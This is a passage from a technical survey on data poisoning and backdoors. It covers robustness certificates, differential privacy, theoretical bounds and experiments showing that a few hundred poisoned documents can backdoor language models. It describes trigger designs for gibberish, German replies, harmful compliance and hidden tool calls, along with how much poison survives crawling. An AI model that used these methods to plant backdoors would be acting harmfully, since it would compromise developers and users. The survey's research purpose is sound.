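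A certificate that covers only changes to the training data can also help against visible triggers. It guarantees that the vote on an image with the trigger is the same as it would be if the training data had been clean, and clean data has no examples that link the trigger to the attacker's label.

The method's limitations, according to the paper, include the need to train many models and a loss of accuracy. Because the noise has to hide the effect of any small group of examples, accuracy tends to fall most on rare cases.

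Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, randomize the data, so the learner itself need not be private. They draw a random subset of the training examples, add noise to the features, the labels and the test input, and then train any learner. They measure how far an attacker can change the distribution of these noisy datasets, and the distribution of anything a learner computes from them can change by no more than that. Their certificates can also account for limits on how far the attacker may alter each example, which helps if poisoned images have to look normal. But the attacker they consider can only replace examples, not add or delete them, and the learner has to work with noisier data.

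### Turning a robust estimator into a private one

In 2009, Dwork and Lei observed that private algorithms are robust and that robust estimators are a good basis for private ones. The median of ordinary data, for instance, should need much less noise than the mean. But differential privacy must hold on every dataset, including the earlier one split evenly between 150 cm and 190 cm, on which the median is unstable.

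Dwork and Lei's solution is called propose-test-release. The algorithm proposes a limit on how far one record can move the estimate. It then privately tests whether the dataset is far from any dataset that breaks this limit. If the test succeeds, the algorithm releases the estimate with noise proportional to the limit. Otherwise, it returns no estimate. This method works for any robust estimator, but *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) reports that its error is larger than that of the paper's own method by a factor of about 1/α.

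Asi and colleagues and, independently, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, found a general conversion that loses much less. Each possible answer t receives a score: the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t, or a value very close to it. The algorithm then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

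e^(−α · score(t) / 2).

Changing one record changes every score by at most 1. The weight of each answer therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(α/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. The probability of an answer is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^α, as differential privacy requires.

The answers are also accurate if the estimator is robust. In a sample of 10,000 people with a median height of 170 cm, about 570 people are between 170 and 171 cm tall, so moving the median to 171 cm takes about 570 changes to the data. With α = 0.1, an answer of 171 cm is about 2 × 10¹² times less likely than 170 cm. The typical error from the random choice is about 0.035 cm, well below the median's standard error of 0.088 cm. With 100 people, the typical error from the random choice would be about 3.5 cm.

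The same method fails for the mean when heights can take any value. One changed record can move the mean anywhere, so every wrong answer has a score of 1. The algorithm would therefore choose almost uniformly from the permitted answers.

### What the conversion costs

Wrong answers have low weights, but there may be a great many of them. If the estimate consists of d numbers, the answers within a distance R of some centre fill a volume about (R/ρ)^d times that of a small ball of radius ρ around the right answer. Asi and colleagues show that, to outweigh them with probability 1 − b, the robust estimator has to withstand about

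2(d · ln(R/ρ + 1) + ln(1/b)) / α

corrupted records. The private estimator's error is then at most four times the robust estimator's error at that level of contamination. With α = 0.1, R/ρ = 1,000 and b = 1%, the formula gives 230 records for a single number and about 14,000 for a hundred numbers. If the robust estimator can afford 2.3 per cent contamination, the dataset needs 10,000 records in the one case and about 600,000 in the other.

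Some of this cost is unavoidable. Hopkins and colleagues consider the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of d directions. An estimate with an error of at most a requires on the order of

d/a² + d/(aα) + (d · ln R)/α

examples, and their method attains this. Even without privacy, the statistician needs the first term. For d = 100, a = 0.1, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the three terms are 10,000, 10,000 and about 6,900, so here privacy slightly less than triples the number of examples, ignoring constants.

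The range R must be finite. Changing all n records turns any dataset into any other, so by group privacy the probability of each possible answer must always be at least e^(−nα) times its highest probability on any dataset. If there were infinitely many well-separated answers, these probabilities would add up to more than 1. Approximate privacy removes this restriction, but the estimator must then be stable on every dataset, not just typical ones. An estimator that shifts along with the data and always gives an answer cannot be stable on every dataset. Hopkins and colleagues therefore let the estimator reject unsuitable datasets, such as the one with two equal groups of heights.

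To score an answer, the algorithm may also have to search through every possible way of changing the records, which takes too long for large datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found polynomial-time versions for some estimators that use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces such searches with conditions that a computer can check quickly. These versions cover the mean and covariance of high-dimensional normal distributions, but not robust estimators in general.

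### What a private estimator guarantees under contamination

In the other direction, a private estimator is already robust to some extent without any conversion. If the error of an α-differentially private estimator exceeds a with probability b on clean data, group privacy limits that probability to e^(kα)·b after k records change. This bound weakens quickly as k grows. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 records, 1 per cent contamination gives a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. To guarantee at most one failure in 100 runs on contaminated data, the estimator must therefore fail at most once in about 2.2 million runs on clean data. With a million records and the same α and contamination rate, the factor is about 10⁴³⁴.

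According to Hopkins and colleagues, Georgiev and Hopkins pointed out in 2022 that private algorithms withstand a constant fraction of corrupted data if their failure probability is small enough. The best slow algorithms often have a failure probability this small, but most fast ones did not at the time.

Another option is to make α smaller as the dataset grows. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study a learner that picks a classifier at random, with probability proportional to e^(−s · training error) for some constant s. One example changes the training error by at most 1/n, so α is at most 2s/n, and contaminating a fraction ε of the data changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(2sε), however large the dataset is. A small s makes the learner stable but less sensitive to training error, which lowers its accuracy by roughly d_VC/s,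 ignoring logarithms. Contamination lowers accuracy by roughly sε. The two losses are equal at s = √(d_VC/ε), where each is √(d_VC·ε).

Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this rate is the best possible against targeted poisoning, up to logarithmic factors, when the class need not contain a perfect classifier. With d_VC = 10 and ε = 0.01%, the rate is about 3 per cent. For a million examples, α would then be about 0.0006, far stricter than the 0.1 in the earlier examples.

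### Where the equivalence stops

For a single bounded number, the two directions almost meet. Asi and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the smallest error of any private estimator equals the smallest error of any estimator that withstands a contamination fraction of order

ln n / (nα),

although the two may have somewhat different failure probabilities. For 10,000 records and α = 0.1, this is about 0.9 per cent. A task on which robust estimation is easy at that level is therefore also easy to do privately, and a task on which it is hard is hard to do privately.

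When the answer consists of d numbers, the general argument leaves a gap of about a factor of d. Sometimes the general conversion is simply wasteful. Suppose a statistician wants each of d means to be accurate to within a, and does not mind if small errors in many of them add up. The conversion then needs a term of order d/(aα), as before. But an attacker who moves one of the means as far as the contamination allows cannot move the others much at the same time, so an estimator can be designed for which few changes reach only a small part of the possible answers. Using this, Hopkins and colleagues replace that term with one of order

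d^(2/3)/(aα^(2/3)) + √d/(aα).

For 10,000 means and α = 0.1, it falls from 100,000/a to about 3,000/a. What privacy requires therefore depends on both how far an attacker can move the estimate and how many different answers the attacker can reach.

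## Keeping a single prediction unchanged

A loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data cares about a single prediction, and a low average error does little to protect it. Theorists have therefore asked how many predictions a learner can protect from an attacker who knows the test input, and how a developer can prove that tampering would not change a particular prediction.

### Prediction stability

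Hanneke and colleagues measure a learner's weakness against such an attacker by the share of predictions that poisoning could change. For a clean sample S and a random test input x, let

λ(ε) = the probability that A(S′)(x) ≠ A(S)(x) for at least one S′ that differs from S in at most a fraction ε of the examples.

A learner is prediction stable if λ(ε) is small. The attacker chooses the changes after seeing x and can make up to εn of them, whereas the weaker kind of algorithmic stability described earlier allows only one random replacement.

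A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, has the weaker property but not the stronger one. With 10,000 examples, a random replacement affects the prediction on a random input only if the old example was the closest or the new one is, which happens at most 0.02 per cent of the time. But an attacker who knows the input x can replace any example with a copy of x that has the wrong label, and this always works. If the classifier instead takes a vote among the 101 nearest examples, one false copy rarely changes the prediction, but 51 false copies, about 0.5 per cent of the data, always form a majority.

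A prediction-stable learner with a small error on clean data is robust, for the same reason as in the earlier triangle inequality. If the attacker can force a wrong answer on x, the learner either got x wrong on the clean data or changed its answer, so

error under attack ≤ error on clean data + λ(ε).

The error under attack is also at least as large as either term alone. The attacker can leave the data unchanged, so the error is at least the clean error. If some S′ changes the answer, the old and new answers cannot both be right, so the attacker can choose a dataset that produces a wrong answer. The error is therefore also at least λ. A learner with a clean error of 3 per cent and a λ of 2 per cent has an error between 3 and 5 per cent under attack.

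### What it costs when the attacker knows the test input

Hanneke and colleagues prove that if some classifier in the class is perfect on clean data, the best possible error under targeted poisoning is of order d_VC·ε. An attacker who does not know the test input can force an error of only about ε, so knowing it increases the error an attacker can force by a factor of about d_VC.

An example with 101 inputs, and a class that can label them in every possible way, shows where the factor comes from. One input makes up 95% of the data, and the other 100 share the remaining 5% equally. With 100,000 training examples, each rare input appears about 50 times. At ε = 0.1%, the attacker can change 100 examples, which is enough to relabel every copy of any one rare input.

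The label of x can't be inferred from the labels of the other inputs, because the class allows every combination. If a learner follows the labels it sees, it will be wrong on whichever rare input the attacker has chosen. Otherwise it can only guess, and for some assignment of the true labels it will be wrong at least half the time. The error is therefore at least about 2.5 per cent, or 25 times ε. An attacker who didn't know the test input could relabel only two of the rare inputs, which would add about 0.1 per cent to the error.

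Hanneke and colleagues reach the order d_VC·ε by splitting the data and taking a vote:

1. Divide the n examples into about 7εn parts, each with about 1/(7ε) examples, and train one classifier on each part.
2. The attacker changes at most εn examples, so it affects about one part in seven. Rounding raises this to one in six at most.
3. If fewer than a sixth of the classifiers would have been wrong about x on clean data, fewer than a third are wrong after the attack, and the majority is still right.
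4. The probability that a sixth or more are wrong on clean data is at most six times the average error of one classifier, by Markov's inequality.
5. A suitable learner has an average error of at most about d_VC/m after m clean examples. Here m is 1/(7ε), so the average error is at most 7ε·d_VC, and the error under attack is at most 42ε·d_VC.

The proven lower bound is ε·d_VC/32 or 1 per cent, whichever is smaller. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than 1,300, and Hanneke and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem.

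The size of each part depends on ε but not on n. A larger dataset therefore adds classifiers to the vote without making each one more accurate, so the guarantee stays the same if the attacker controls a fixed share of the data. If the attacker controls a fixed number of examples, ε falls as the dataset grows, so the parts can grow too. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that the error under attack can then fall to zero.

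A vote among linear classifiers is usually not a linear classifier itself, which makes it slower to run and harder to interpret. Hanneke and colleagues show that a single linear classifier can replace the vote, because one always exists that agrees with the majority wherever fewer than 1/d_VC of the voters dissent. The voters therefore have to be much closer to unanimous, and the proven error bound rises to 20ε·d_VC³.

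### The poisoned coin

In practice, a class rarely contains a perfect classifier. Two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, and then no rule that uses only the form can be right about both. The relevant measure is then the excess error, which is a classifier's error minus that of the best classifier in the class.

Hanneke and colleagues reduce this case to a game with a coin. The attacker picks the coin's probability of heads, p. The learner sees n tosses and has to predict the next one, but the attacker knows how the next toss came out and may change εn of the n tosses before the learner sees them. Without an attack, the learner could find out which side is more likely and always predict it. Its error would be the smaller of p and 1 − p.

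Suppose the learner predicts whichever side came up more often. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 500. Changing 1,500 tosses, or 0.15 per cent, lets the attacker get the majority they want 99.9 per cent of the time. The learner's error is then nearly 100 per cent, while the lowest possible error without the attack is 50 per cent.

Every deterministic learner has the same weakness. Unless it is always wrong at p = 0 or p = 1, it must predict tails when every toss is tails and heads when every toss is heads. Its probability of predicting heads therefore goes from 0 to 1 as p does, and because the change is continuous, the probability is exactly one half at some p. A theorem of Talagrand's implies that at this p, the attacker can get either prediction from almost any sample by changing about √(n ln 2n) tosses. With a million tosses, that is about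 3,800, or 0.4 per cent.

Hanneke and colleagues (2022) state that an attacker can raise a deterministic learner's error to at least twice the best possible error. In the successor paper, Chornomaz and colleagues write that the attacker can push it close to 1. Both statements follow from the same proof. The learner's error approaches 1 on a coin for which the best possible error is at most one half, so twice the best possible error is at most 1.

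This also explains how Hanneke and colleagues can prove a positive result for deterministic learners. They show that splitting and voting keeps the error below C times the best possible error, plus a term of order d_VC·ε, for some constant C. This bound is useful when the best possible error is small, but trivial when that error is near one half and C is at least 2. If a coin shows heads 10 per cent of the time, an attacker has to change about 40 per cent of the tosses to reverse the majority. Deterministic learners that follow the majority are therefore vulnerable mainly on inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely.

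### How randomness helps

A learner can limit the attack's effect by predicting the majority among 1/ε tosses chosen at random. At ε = 1%, it samples about 100 tosses, of which the attacker has changed about one. For a fair coin, the attacker can lower the share of heads from 50% to 49%, which reduces the probability of a heads majority in the sample from 50% to about 42%. The learner's error then rises from 50% to about 58%, instead of to nearly 100%. In general, the excess error is of order √ε.

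Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than this order. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads when its data come from a coin with probability p. At ε = 1%, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the learner does well on clean data, F(0.4) is at most 0.1 and F(0.6) is at least 0.9. Otherwise it picks the less likely side more than 10 per cent of the time on one of these coins. Each such mistake costs 0.2, so its excess error is more than 2 percentage points without any attack.
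2. F therefore rises by at least 0.8 between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. Divide this interval into ten steps of width 0.02. On at least one of them, F rises by 0.08 or more.
3. The attacker picks the coin in the middle of that step. By changing about 1 per cent of the tosses, it can make the data look as if they came from either end of the step.
4. If the toss to be predicted is heads, the attacker chooses the lower end, and if it is tails, the upper end. This adds at least 3 percentage points to the best possible error.

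Either way, the learner's excess error is at least 2 percentage points. For smaller ε, the interval has width of order √ε and contains about 1/√ε steps, so F rises by order √ε on at least one of them.

For larger classes, Chornomaz and colleagues use d_VC coins, each of which supplies an equal share of the data. An attacker who knows which coin the learner has to predict corrupts only that coin's tosses, and so can corrupt a fraction d_VC·ε of them. This suggests an excess error of order √(d_VC·ε). The learner might still infer something about that coin from the others, so the attacker draws each coin's probability independently from a suitable distribution, which makes the other coins uninformative.

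Chornomaz and colleagues match this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with the learner described earlier that picks classifiers at random and favours those with low training error. Small random samples are not enough for general classes, because many standard learners can change their answer when a few examples change. For an infinite class, the learner also draws a random subsample of on the order of √(d_VC/ε) examples and keeps one classifier for each way of labelling it. With d_VC = 10 and ε = 0.01%, the subsample has about 300 examples and very likely contains no poisoned examples.

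The constants in these bounds are poor. The proven upper limit on the excess error is 36·√(d_VC·ε)·ln(e/(d_VC·ε)), which falls below one half only when d_VC·ε is less than about one in a million. The bounds are more useful for describing how the excess error grows with the attacker's share of the data. If that share falls by a factor of 100, the excess error falls by a factor of 100 when a perfect classifier exists, but only by about 10 when none does. Collecting more data does not improve the second rate, since Chornomaz and colleagues construct a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes.

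The learner's random choices do not have to be secret. Suppose the learner draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is below the probability of heads that its method gives. If the attacker can lower that probability from 0.50 to 0.42, it changes the prediction only when r lies between the two values, which happens 8 per cent of the time. An attacker who knows r can tell when the attack will work, but cannot make it work more often. For any fixed r the learner is deterministic, and the attack succeeds for some coin, but the attacker has to pick the coin before the learner draws r.

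### Certificates by partition and vote

Bounds on λ limit the share of predictions an attacker can change, but the bank wants a certificate for a particular application.

Retraining on every possible altered dataset would show the largest number of changes that can be made without affecting a prediction, but there may be infinitely many such datasets. In 2020, Levine and Feizi proposed a method that gives a smaller but easily computed number. It splits the data into disjoint parts, trains a model on each part, and returns the label with the most votes.

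Suppose 230 models vote on an application, 180 for refusal and 50 for approval. An example that belongs to only one part can change only one vote. If 64 votes switch from refusal to approval, the count is 116 to 114 and the application is still refused. A 65th switch produces a tie. The certificate is therefore 64, or 65 if ties go to the original winner.

Levine and Feizi assign each example to a part by a hash, a fixed calculation that depends only on the example, so an insertion or a deletion affects only one part. If the parts were consecutive blocks of 100 examples, inserting one example at the start would shift all the later ones and could affect every model. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an insertion and can affect two parts, so the certificate of 64 covers only 32 replacements. If the positions of the examples are fixed, as Hanneke and colleagues assume, it covers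 64 replacements. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a model could change its vote without any change in its data.

This certificate applies to the exact vote that the developer uses, unlike a certificate from private training. It requires no assumption about the clean data, the type of model or the kind of poison, so the models can be neural networks and the poisoned examples can look normal.

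This method lowers accuracy because each model trains on only one part of the data. Each changed example can switch one vote, so the number of changes a certificate covers can never exceed half the number of parts. To certify a prediction against changes to a fraction ε of n training examples, the developer needs more than 2εn parts, which leaves each model fewer than 1/(2ε) examples. At ε = 1%, that is fewer than 50 examples, regardless of the dataset's size. The method therefore works for tasks that a model can learn from very little data. According to the lethal dose conjecture, no defence can do much better on tasks that need more.

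Training requires only moderate computation by comparison. Each example goes into one model, so if training time is proportional to the amount of data, training all the models takes about as long as training one on the full dataset. Each prediction, however, requires running every model. Later researchers improved the certificates by changing how the parts overlap or how the votes are counted, for instance by holding a run-off between the two leading labels.

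### Random subsets

The developer can also draw the training sets at random. In bagging, each model trains on k examples drawn with replacement from the full dataset. If an attacker has replaced m of the n examples, a random set contains none of them with probability (1 − m/n)^k. No label's expected share of the vote can therefore change by more than

t = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

With 60,000 examples, random sets of 100, and two labels, one of which wins 90 per cent of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as t is below 0.4, which allows 305 replaced examples. With the same majority, a fixed partition into 600 parts of 100 examples certifies the prediction against 239 replacements. The partition's certificate is smaller because an attacker can put each replaced example in a different part, whereas a random set sometimes contains several replaced examples, and the extra ones have no further effect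 on its vote.

But the bound for random sets applies to the expected vote over all possible sets, which the developer can only estimate by training many models. To certify predictions with 99.9 per cent confidence, Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each configuration on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Bagging also limits how much data each model can train on, because with sets of k examples, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only up to a contamination fraction of about 0.69/k, compared with 0.5/k for a partition.

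### Adding noise

The guarantees for partitioning and plain bagging assume that a single poisoned example takes complete control of any model trained on it. This is too pessimistic if the attacker can make only small changes to each image, for example because human reviewers would catch larger ones. Adding random noise to the training data can then make the changed images hard to distinguish from the originals.

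Earlier methods each handled a particular type of noise. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, adds normally distributed noise to the whole training set without drawing subsets. BagFlip, by Zhang and colleagues, combines bagging with random changes to discrete features and labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues used random label changes against attackers who flip labels. They avoided training thousands of models by using linear regression, for which a formula gives the effect of the noise.

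The October 2026 framework of Rose and Oprea covers all these types of noise. They describe an attacker by four limits: how many training examples it can alter, how far it can move each one's features, whether it can change labels, and how far it can move the test input.

The framework uses f-divergences to measure how much such an attacker can change the distribution of the noisy data. This distribution is ν without the attack and μ with it. For any convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is the average of f(μ/ν) over ν. Total variation distance is the case f(u) = |u − 1|/2.

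There are nᵏ ways to draw k examples from n, far too many to analyse one at a time. But for a given noise and attacker, only the number s of altered examples in the draw matters, and it can take just k + 1 values. Rose and Oprea show that the overall divergence is at most the average, over s, of the divergence for each value. If each altered example moves by at most a distance a and the noise has standard deviation σ, the vote shares can change by at most

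the average of 2Φ(a√s / 2σ) − 1,

where s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n.

Suppose each model is trained on 100 images, the attacker has altered 0.5 per cent of the data, and σ is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Without noise, the attack can shift the vote by up to 39 percentage points. With noise, the limit is 28 points if the attacker can change each image by a distance of 1, equivalent to turning one black pixel white. If the attacker can change each image by a distance of 2, the limit is 38 points, so the noise gives almost no protection.

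The MNIST experiments show the same pattern. With σ = 0.5, the noise enlarged the certificates considerably for changes of up to 1, but for changes of up to 2 they were almost the same as with plain bagging. More noise would hide larger changes but also make the digits harder to recognise. Against an attacker who can alter images freely, the developer does better with bagging alone.

Total variation can give a weaker guarantee than necessary. Suppose that with noise of σ = 0.5, the models give a test image the right label with probability 0.999, and the attacker moves the image by a distance of 1. Total variation guarantees only that this probability stays above 0.32, while the exact lower limit for normally distributed noise is 0.86. Rose and Oprea therefore also use hockey-stick divergences, which compare μ with β times ν for every β and are closely related to approximate differential privacy.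 If the developer knows these divergences exactly, no method that uses only the vote shares can give a larger certificate.

The largest improvement was against backdoor attacks. Rose and Oprea compared their method with RAB on telling 1s from 7s, with an attacker who could change each poisoned training image and the test image by a distance of 1. When the attacker could poison more than 0.5 per cent of the data, RAB certified practically nothing. With 2 per cent poisoned, the new method had a certified accuracy of over 45 per cent, meaning that it classified this share of the test images correctly and proved that the attack could not change the answer.

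The difference comes from drawing subsets. If the attacker alters 260 out of 13,000 images, RAB has to mask all 260 changes at once, which have a combined distance of √260, or about 16. A random set of 100 images contains about two altered ones, with a combined distance of about 1.4.

The new method is far ahead of RAB, but its 45 per cent certified accuracy at 2 per cent contamination did not clearly beat a learner that ignores its data and always answers "1". That learner is right on about half of these images, and poisoning cannot change its answers, so its certified accuracy is about 50 per cent at every level of contamination.

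Normally distributed noise did best in most tests. Uniform noise was competitive only when the attacker had a limit on the sum of the changes to all pixels and contamination was below about 1.2 per cent. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes, where it extended the certificates for 1s and 7s to as much as 3.5 per cent contamination. An image with noisy pixels is often still recognisable, but the learner has only the label to identify what the image shows.

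Rose and Oprea list having to train thousands of models as a limitation, and doing so is prohibitive for large language models. They also re-derive a method from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* that needs less computation. It splits the training data into fixed parts, trains one model on each, and adds noise only to the test input. The developer can then reuse the same models for every certificate, but noise no longer hides small changes to the training data.

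### Attackers who respond during training

The definitions so far let the attacker change the data once, before training. But an attacker who rates a chatbot's answers, for example, may see how the model changes and adjust the next ratings in response.

A certificate from a fixed partition covers every dataset within its limit, no matter when such an attacker chose each example or what it had seen by then. This assumes that only the attacker's own contributions change. If honest users respond to the model's answers, early poison can also alter what they contribute later, and the number of changed examples may be much larger than the number the attacker wrote.

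Random subsets need more protection because the bound above assumes that the attacker commits to its changes before the developer draws the subsets. An attacker who sees the draws first can alter the examples that occur in the most subsets. Chornomaz and colleagues' result on public randomness suggests a way around this in theory, because their construction makes the learner's random number useless to the attacker. But the construction requires the exact probability of each answer, which a developer training large models can only estimate.

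Another approach follows the training process itself. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) analyze gradient descent with abstract interpretation, a software verification technique that tracks a range of possible values instead of a single one. This gives a range that contains every parameter setting the poison could lead to. If all models in the range give the same answer, the poison cannot change the prediction. A range that allows for the worst poison at each step should also cover an attacker who reacts between steps, though the range will tend to widen as training goes on.

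### Unchanged or correct?

All these certificates guarantee that the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data, but not that it is correct. If all 230 models predict the same wrong label, the vote is 230 to 0 and the certificate is 114, the largest the method can give.

In 2022, Balcan, Blum, Hanneke and Sharma studied robustly reliable learners, which certify that a prediction is correct despite targeted poisoning. Chornomaz and colleagues describe this as more demanding than certifying that a prediction is unchanged. It requires an assumption about the clean data, such as that some classifier in the class labels all of it correctly. That classifier can disagree only with examples the attacker has corrupted, so if there are at most k of these, it makes at most k errors on the training data. If all classifiers in the class that make at most k errors give x the same label,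 that label must therefore be correct.

For example, suppose that the correct rule is to approve everyone above a certain income, and that the training data switch from refusals to approvals at £30,000. A new applicant earns £35,000, and the data include 50 approved applicants who earn between those amounts. Any cut-off above £35,000 would misclassify all 50, so approval is correct if the attacker has corrupted fewer than 50 examples. If the data include only five applicants in that range, an attacker with ten changes could have invented them all, and the learner must decline to answer.

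An attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples cannot defeat this kind of certificate, because the perfect classifier always remains among the candidates. However, 65 such insertions can exhaust a stability certificate, which counts every changed example whether or not its label is correct.

The assumption of a perfect classifier is hard to check, and small departures from it have large effects. If 5 per cent of 1,000 clean labels disagree with the best rule, the learner has to allow for 50 errors in addition to any poisoned labels, so it will abstain on many more applicants. Even when all the remaining rules agree on an applicant, their answer may be wrong, because that applicant may be one of the exceptions. A stability certificate is still valid in this case, but it guarantees only that the learner would have given the same answer without the poison.

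## Poisoned language models: number of documents or fraction of the data

More training data protects a language model if an attack must poison a fixed share of the data. If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, more data helps the attacker, because a larger collection of web pages offers more places to plant them.

Until 2025, researchers usually measured the size of these attacks as a share of the training data. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of a model's pretraining data can plant backdoors. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

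### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each of these eight combinations, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

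Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A value of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

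The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack did not weaken even though this share fell by a factor of about 22.

The models grew along with the datasets, so these runs alone cannot rule out that clean data dilute the poison. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset any dilution. The runs on half and double the data kept the model's size fixed and gave similar results, but their dataset sizes differ by only a factor of four.

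### What changes the number

A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints throughout training. Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point, adding poisoned texts that switched from English to German after the trigger. The model processed a batch of 1,024 examples in each training step. The researchers varied how many batches contained poisoned texts and what share of each such batch was poisoned. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

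The attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison, so extra poisoned examples within one step are partly wasted. In another test, four batches made entirely of poison were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. But four such batches hold about 4,100 examples, so the required number of examples is constant only for a given attack and a given way of spreading the poison across batches.

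The clearest test of dilution comes from fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here Souly and colleagues kept the model fixed and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. For k poisoned examples in a dataset of n, they fitted the success rate as

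0.86 · n^(−0.86^k).

According to this formula, when there is 100 times as much data, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made more difference than the size of the dataset. When they reduced the learning rate multiplier from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90.

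### Later experiments

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but gives very different values for that number. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested backdoors meant to make models agree to harmful requests that contain a trigger word. About 50 poisoned examples were enough for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. A similar number made GPT-3.5 Turbo reply only "Sure" and stop, without giving any harmful content. The count of successful backdoors therefore depends on whether such a reply is considered a success.

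*SilentCall* (2026) describes an attack on agents, models that can operate other software through "tool calls". The attack made a 4-billion-parameter model issue a hidden tool call when the trigger appeared. In 161 fine-tuning runs, no backdoor reached 90 per cent success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, the runs are better evidence that a large poisoned fraction is not enough for the attack to succeed than that adding clean data never weakens it.

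| Source | Stage | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Size of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | Between 100 and 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Answers in German | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning (Llama) | Agreement to harmful requests | About 50 | 1,000 to 10,000 examples |
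| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | Hidden tool call | About 750 to 1,000 | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

Larger models may take fewer poisoned examples to backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) attacked adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the rest of the model stays unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. But the larger model had only one to three runs at each poison level, and chance can matter a lot near the threshold. In one setting of *SilentCall*, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, yet their backdoors succeeded between 23 and 99.7 per cent of the time.

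*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes an attack that neither a larger number nor a larger share of poisoned examples reliably strengthens. The poisoned examples are one model's answers to prompts that begin with the user name Michael, and the clean examples are the original model's answers to other prompts. A third model, trained on 30,000 examples from the two sources, answers prompts from "Michael" in German 58.7 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of the examples are poisoned. The rate is zero if none or all of the examples are poisoned. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples, without any clean ones, never produced more than 4 per cent German answers.

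This does not contradict the theory. The worst damage an attacker can do cannot fall as the budget grows, because the attacker can always leave part of a larger budget unused. But a developer who tests suspicious data without the clean data that will surround it may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Getting in and staying in

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how much of the poison planted in websites' public discussion sections survives web crawling and the developer's selection of data. If 1 per cent survives, for instance, an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set has to plant 25,000.

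Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the backdoors' success rate fell slowly. The backdoors had all worked almost perfectly at first, but they faded at different speeds depending on how the poison had been spread. In the Llama experiments, poison at the start of fine-tuning lost nearly all its effect after enough clean examples.

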